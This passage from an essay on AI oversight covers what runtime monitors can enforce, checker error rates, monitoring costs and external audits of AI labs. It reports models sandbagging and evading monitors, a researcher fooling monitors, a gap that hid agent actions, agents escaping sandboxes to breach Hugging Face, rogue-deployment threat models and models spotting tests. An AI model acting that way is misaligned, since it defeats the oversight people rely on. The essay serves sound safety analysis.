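If the overseer tests each folder *m* times and the replies are independent, the chance of passing every test is at most 4<sup>−*m*</sup>, or less than one in a thousand after five tests per folder. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to an agent that can tell two inputs apart only some of the time. An overseer also cannot test every possible input to an agent that reads ordinary text, and the paper does not estimate how many tests would be enough.

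A more serious complication is that models can copy. Under the theory, every route from an input to a reply counts as perception, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word counts as distinguishing every input from every other. It can pass the echo test without understanding anything. The theorem about exposing missing distinctions therefore rarely applies to such a model, and its wrong answers usually reflect a lack of competence. The results about imitation and the overseer's own limits are more useful for language-model agents.

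The theory proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that an agent can compute one. To do so, it would need to know how the weaker agent behaves and how the overseer perceives that behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Chloe Li, Phuong and Siegel, which Mahran discusses, researchers prompted models to underperform while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did, so it still caught most of them. An imperfect imitation doesn't prove concealment either, because some honest agent might make the same mistakes.

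### What a monitor can enforce by halting an agent

A rule can forbid an action whatever the agent's reason for it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches the steps of a single run and can only halt the program before a forbidden step. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

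1. It judges each run by itself.
2. Once a run has broken it, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

If τ is the part of the run that has already happened, σ is any continuation, and *R* is true of runs that obey the rule, the second condition says that

not *R*(τ) implies not *R*(τσ)

Computer scientists call rules that meet all three conditions safety properties. Such a rule requires only that a specified bad event never happen, and it may have little to do with safety in the ordinary sense.

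One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. For an agent, the rule might be "never send anything outside the company after reading a confidential document". The monitor records only whether the agent has read such a document, and halts the agent if it then tries to send anything outside the company. A monitor can similarly keep a running total of purchases. The twenty $9,000 orders described earlier therefore get through because the rule is badly written, not because of a limit on what monitors can enforce.

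A monitor that can only halt an agent can prevent bad events, but it cannot ensure that a good one eventually happens. For example, it cannot enforce the rule "deliver every order that a customer has paid for". It can block every other action until the agent delivers, but the agent might simply do nothing. No finite record would prove that the agent had broken the rule, because the delivery could still come later.

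Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If an agent must report a fault within an hour, the hour will pass even if the monitor halts the agent. If the agent must report the fault before taking ten more actions, the monitor can halt it before the tenth. This prevents further actions without a report, but the fault may remain unreported.

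Schneider also requires, as the third premise does, that the monitor receive every relevant step and be protected from the program. For the rule about confidential documents, this means identifying every way the agent could read or send one.

Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which studies monitors for agents that use tools, cites earlier work on ones that hold an action back and insert it later. For the paid order, the governance layer could hold the customer's payment until the carrier confirms delivery. If the agent then did nothing, the customer would not have paid for goods that never arrived.

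*ProbGuard* (2025) learns from past runs how an agent tends to move between a limited number of states, estimates the probability that the current run will remain safe, and raises an alert if that probability falls too low. This can give an earlier warning, but the forecast is not a guarantee, and it depends on the agent continuing to behave as it did in the past.

### Rules that compare several runs

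Suppose an agent reads a confidential plan to close an office and then tells a customer that appointments there will end in March. This is a leak if the agent took the date from the plan, but not if it would have written the same thing without the plan. An observer can't tell which from the run alone, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done if the plan had been different.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, study rules that apply to a system's whole set of possible runs. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. The equivalent rule for an agent is "nothing in a public reply may depend on confidential material". Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that requirements about knowledge and robustness also involve comparing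 runs.

An agent's motive can raise the same difficulty. For example, one way to find out whether a web page prompted an agent to send a log to an outside service is to ask whether the agent would have sent it without reading the page. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the limits on monitors to current protections for agents, and concludes that these protections cannot enforce rules about purpose when the rules require comparing one run with another.

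An overseer who can restart the agent can sometimes make the comparison by running two copies with the same public material but different confidential plans. If the public replies differ, something about the plan has affected them. Clarkson and Schneider prove that when *k* runs (here, two) are always enough to demonstrate a violation, the overseer can treat the rule as an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side.

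The two copies must make the same random choices, or their replies may differ by chance. A finite number of comparisons can expose a leak but cannot rule one out for every possible plan. The overseer also needs a test environment, since it cannot repeat a real deletion or payment to see what would have happened.

For some rules, no finite set of runs can prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs, where further quick responses could always bring the average down. The same is true of some secrecy rules, such as one that lets public replies vary at random but requires every reply to remain possible whatever the secret is. A missing reply doesn't prove a violation, because it might still appear in the next run.

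A monitor that watches only one run can enforce a stricter rule instead. Forbidding all outside messages after the agent reads a confidential document ensures that its replies don't leak the contents, if the rule covers every way of sending information. But the rule also blocks harmless replies, so it produces more false alarms.

Even when the evidence differs, finding the difference may take too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient outside filter can reliably distinguish harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones.

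### What an overseer can still do

An overseer who cannot tell two situations apart can choose a limit that is acceptable in both. If an agent's spending is capped at $500 a day, its owner can lose no more than that each day through its purchases, whether the agent is careless, misled or pursuing an aim of its own. The overseer doesn't need to know which of these is true, but every purchase must be checked against the cap, and the rule must be written correctly.

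Correct rules are harder to write than the example suggests. The policy in *Tether* (2026), a rule engine that tracks an agent's earlier actions, has 24 rules and many exceptions, and the paper warns that policies of this size are prone to error. It addresses this by stating a property that the policy must preserve through any sequence of actions. A language model then tries to write a proof or find a counterexample. A program called Lean checks each step of any proof, so an error by the language model cannot make an invalid proof pass. The proof covers only the stated property and the policy as written, not the accuracy of the facts the rule engine receives.

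A task may also be unsafe as a whole even when each action stays within its limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing rules on agents, finds that monitors that act while an agent is running usually offer guarantees only for the next step or a short period. It concludes that no current system reliably extends these guarantees to whole tasks at scale.

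More evidence helps when it distinguishes between situations that call for different decisions. In the example of the four folders, an overseer who already knows who owns a folder still needs to learn from a source the agent does not control whether the folder is backed up. Knowing the folder's size or age would not help the overseer apply the policy.

The owner can also limit what the agent can see or do. An agent that never receives the confidential plan cannot reveal it, so nobody has to determine whether a public reply depends on the plan. If the task requires the plan, the owner can have the agent draft the reply and a person send it. That person may still miss a leak, but can compare the draft with the plan before sending the reply.

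Somebody with access to the model's weights can even change the agent to learn more about it. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose results Mahran discusses, added random noise to models that they had told to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The theorem about perfect imitation still holds, because it applies only to an unchanged agent. But the evidence was weaker when the researchers gave the model only an incentive to underperform. The method may also work less well on harder tasks, where noise could destroy an ability before revealing that the model was hiding it.

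## What evidence justifies relying on a governance layer

The fifth premise is that the safety gain is not cancelled by false alarms or by the extra autonomy people give an agent because it is checked. A low miss rate in tests cannot establish this, because the outcome also depends on how rare dangerous actions are and on what people let the agent do once they trust the checker. An overseer who did not run the tests must also decide whether to believe the people who did.

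### A million tool calls

Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls and 100 of them are dangerous. Both figures are assumptions. The error rates are the ones Anthropic measured for auto mode in March 2026, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. If those rates applied here and every call reached the checker, it would give these verdicts:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
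| Harmless | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

The checker stops most of the dangerous actions, but only about 2% of its blocks are correct (83 of roughly 4,083). If *b* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

If 1,000 actions per million were dangerous instead of 100, about 17% of blocks would be correct, and if only 10 were, about 0.2% would be. The true rate is hard to establish because somebody has to recognise a dangerous action to count it.

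How much the false alarms matter depends on who deals with them. In auto mode the agent usually looks for another route, so a needless block may delay it by only seconds. If a person spent one minute on each block, finding the 83 dangerous actions would take about 68 hours, and that person would soon learn that almost every alarm is false.

The number of actions a checker blocks is weak evidence of its value. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the checker is useful without slowing legitimate work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms occur independently. The same figure could therefore occur even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

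Auto mode would catch more dangerous actions if it used only the first of its two passes, which is stricter. At that pass's measured error rates, it would stop about ten more of the dangerous actions and block about 81,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 8,000 for each extra dangerous action stopped. If a needless block costs ten cents in delay, stopping each extra dangerous action would cost about $800. That would be well worth paying to protect a production database, but not a draft that somebody can retype.

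### How much extra autonomy the gain can absorb

An earlier example used invented figures to show how added autonomy can cancel a checker's benefit. With auto mode's 17% miss rate, if the agent attempts *k* times as many dangerous actions as before, the number that take effect is

100 × *k* × 0.17

If a checker misses 17% of dangerous actions, its benefit disappears when the agent attempts about 5.9 times (1 ÷ 0.17) as many as it would without a checker. For example, if the agent attempts 600 dangerous actions instead of 100, 102 take effect, compared with 100 without a checker.

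The break-even point is the reciprocal of the miss rate, so it is as uncertain as that rate. The confidence interval for Anthropic's 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which gives break-even points from about 11 down to 3.3. With the 81% overall miss rate that Ji and colleagues found in their much harder test, the break-even point would be about 1.2, so an owner who let dangerous attempts rise by about a quarter would lose the whole gain.

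The sixfold increase is also an assumption, and the nearest published figure is much smaller. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion, about 21 would take effect instead of 17. However, counts of finished pull requests don't measure how much of that work the agent did unwatched. Some customers now run agents overnight, and an owner may also give a trusted agent access to more systems.

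Most users who switch to auto mode previously approved commands by hand, though the trial with 1,053 testers suggests that this stops few dangerous ones. If manual approval stopped 13.6% of dangerous actions, as it did in that trial, the break-even point would fall from 5.9 to about 5.1.

Whether the break-even point is the right test depends on who bears the harm. An owner who gets six times as much useful work for the same number of accidents may be satisfied, but a customer whose records the agent can delete gets none of the extra work and cares about the number of accidents per month.

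### Flagged sessions in May and June 2026

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, mentioned earlier, comes closer to the evidence an owner needs because it measures harm in ordinary use rather than verdicts on test cases. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come only from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. The grading model scored severity from 0 for reversible changes, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Scores of 7 or more, for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious harm.

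Auto mode had a lower rate of serious unrequested harm than manual approval (2.4% versus 6.3%), and lower rates at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This is encouraging and is the only published evidence of its kind on auto mode, but several other factors could explain part of the difference.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. Suppose its systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse per session. Auto mode is worse whenever the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Nothing suggests that they do, but auto mode sessions can run longer, which gives the systems more to flag.

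Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. Users who follow this advice approve commands manually in the sessions where production-level harm is possible, which alone would raise the rate for manual approval.

The grading model may make the same mistakes as the checker. Most of auto mode's misses in March came from classifying an unrequested action as one the user had agreed to. If the grading model does the same, it would record that harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Manually approved sessions did not pass through the checker first, so they should contain fewer harmful actions of the kind that both models misclassify. Anthropic does not name the grading model or report how often people agreed with its grades.

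Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the comparison to explain why auto mode would become the default, in the same post that describes the increase in output. The company chose which measures to report, though its interest is no reason to think the numbers are false. For a better test, Anthropic could stagger the launch by giving auto mode to a random half of new users first, count serious incidents in all their sessions rather than only flagged ones, and have graders who do not know which mode was used assess a sample. Reporting the results both per task and per user would also measure the effect of extra autonomy.

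### What monitoring costs

Money limits how much checking an owner will do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

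This makes a pause the default, which protects against an alert that nobody can resolve. But an hour is a long time for an agent that can delete a file in a second, so the system also needs checks that block individual actions.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two results. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, and the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI expanded the system in response to that incident. A new incident in September is a better test. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, one detection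 does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar events produced no alert.

Running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one on whatever it flags can reduce the cost enormously. According to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Anthropic used this method to cut the overhead of the classifiers that screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%. Invented figures show how that is possible. If the cheap check adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model, the full check adds 25%, and only 2% of traffic needs the full check, the total is

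0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%

The saving depends on the cheap check, because anything it passes never reaches the expensive one.

A governance layer needs records and human reviewers as well as computation. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify customers' identities, retrieve their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Recording every reasoning step and tool call may be too expensive, and different companies hold parts of the record and do not share them. Someone with relevant expertise must also review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% in cybersecurity, where analysts can face thousands of alerts a day.

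Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets less than one that checks loan applications. This is sensible if the owner classifies the risks correctly. Auto mode's exemption for file edits was such a decision, and it let through many of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' test. Srikumar and Nguyen also point to recording only one in every thousand network packets. Sampling at that rate can reveal a pattern that repeats thousands of times, but it would miss a single destructive command 99.9% of the time.

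### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an external assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally and the safeguards around them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

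METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so checkers that read this reasoning were likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

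The most direct evidence comes from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors because they would have to do that planning in writing.

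The inference depends on models continuing to reveal their plans, and a separate experiment in METR's *Notes* gives some reason for caution. A small amount of extra training on instructions about how to write the chain of thought raised four models' average control over it from 2.9% to 8.8%, on tasks unlike those in the training. Their control is still low, but a developer could cause such an increase unintentionally.

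The companies could not veto METR's public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company approved the release of its own non-public information and, until it did, could withdraw without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions.

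These pressures exist even though METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR had raised $71 million in donations in six months and refuses money from the companies it evaluates and their employees, but that some of its staff used to work at those companies. METR's dependence on developers for access is more serious, because it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.

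### The access outsiders get

An outside assessor has less to gain from a favourable verdict than the developer does, but usually sees less of the evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the assessor can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the assessment allows. At the lowest of its three levels, the assessor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, with minimal background information. The middle level adds substantial information and partial access to the model's internals. At the highest, the assessor can examine activations, retrain the model and read comprehensive documentation.

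Each restriction can cause evaluators to miss a danger. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to design a test for that model or to repeat a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Wider access would also increase the risk of leaks and take up the developer's staff time, but they think companies can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms.

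Reviewers with more access to a monitoring system can find more of its flaws. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to review its monitoring, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. A test that only submitted actions to the monitor and recorded its verdicts might never have found this vulnerability, because the monitor gives no verdict on an action it does not receive. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

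In October 2026, METR published a proposal for assessing unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. METR asks for about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. This access would let an assessor look for problems the company had not shown it, run new experiments, and trace unexpected results to their causes.

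OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors provide less evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study of misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run is narrower than METR proposed. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Mother Jones concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine describes come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

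According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is more generous, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

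| Arrangement | What the assessors could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models, raw chains of thought and selected non-public information | METR wrote the report; companies approved their own non-public information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some staff | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the reviewers could not disclose redactions on their own |
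| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic has no veto but can request removals in narrow categories; METR can describe and dispute these |

An assessor can get more access without the public getting more evidence. METR investigated in depth how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic's if it had received only a summary. If an assessor can describe what it removed and say whether its conclusions depend on that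 material, readers have at least some basis for that trust.

### What made pollution auditors more truthful

There is good experimental evidence from another field on how to make outside auditors more honest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certification over inaccurate reports. Yet audits were often priced below what the measurements cost to take, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

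Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half the factories in each region and made four changes there:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
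2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and auditors reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the result held in comparisons of the same auditor's reports under each. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

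A survey about six months after the last audit found that the factories had also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the most risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reports became more accurate when accuracy began to affect pay in the second year, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

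The lesson about who appoints auditors applies fairly well to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors, and an assessor that wants to return has a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money. A regulator or an industry fund could assign assessors instead. Independent pay would matter less for METR, which already relies on donors, than for a commercial firm such as Apollo. But a factory in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure, whereas the companies in METR's pilot could withdraw.

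Back-checks are harder to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney a fortnight later and expect a similar reading, but no comparable measurement exists for an agent's aims. For a governance layer, the closest equivalent is to have a second assessor examine a random sample of the actions that the checker allowed. In the example at the start of this section, only 17 of about 996,000 allowed actions were dangerous, so a sample of 10,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. A small sample was enough in Gujarat because false reports were so common. Assessors of a governance layer would have to concentrate on risky kinds of action, or insert test actions that they know to be dangerous.

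### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular use. It starts with a precise claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Aviation and nuclear power use this method. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case lets a critic see which claim lacks support.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new capabilities make it hard to analyse AI systems as rigorously as aircraft. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted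 against its developer's intentions.

For a governance layer, the top claim might be a limit on the number of dangerous actions that take effect in a year. The expected number is the number of attempts, *A*, times the overall miss rate given earlier, with *c* for coverage and *m* for the checker's own miss rate:

*A* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 attempts, 99% of them reach the checker, and the checker misses 5% of those. About six attempts would take effect. Even with a perfect checker, one would still take effect because it never reaches the checker. The safety case would need evidence for each of the three numbers, and the owner would have to revise it whenever the agent received more freedom, since that changes the number of attempts (*A*).

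The miss rate is the easiest to support with tests, but it takes many. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses less than 1% of dangerous actions, an assessor needs about 300 independent test cases with no misses. The result applies only to dangers like those in the test, and prepared examples can be misleading, as they were for models that judged their own work. A September 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* lists the claims that must hold for a monitor that checks and blocks individual actions to be effective, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps.

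The number of attempts is much harder to estimate, because it depends partly on the agent's aims. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. Assessors can check whether the model can fool the test, or plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Recent models may be getting better at fooling such tests. In a METR study published in November 2026, AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that newer models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. A model that can do this could behave well in alignment tests whatever its aims.

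OpenAI has since put part of its proposal into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company relies on several layers of protection so that no single failure is decisive. For example, it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them. Its advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them.

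OpenAI therefore both writes the argument and judges whether it is good enough, which is closer to the old arrangement in Gujarat than to the new one. Its agreement with Transluce, another of the four assessors, lets an outside group read some of the safety-case documentation alongside OpenAI's alignment tests. The first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
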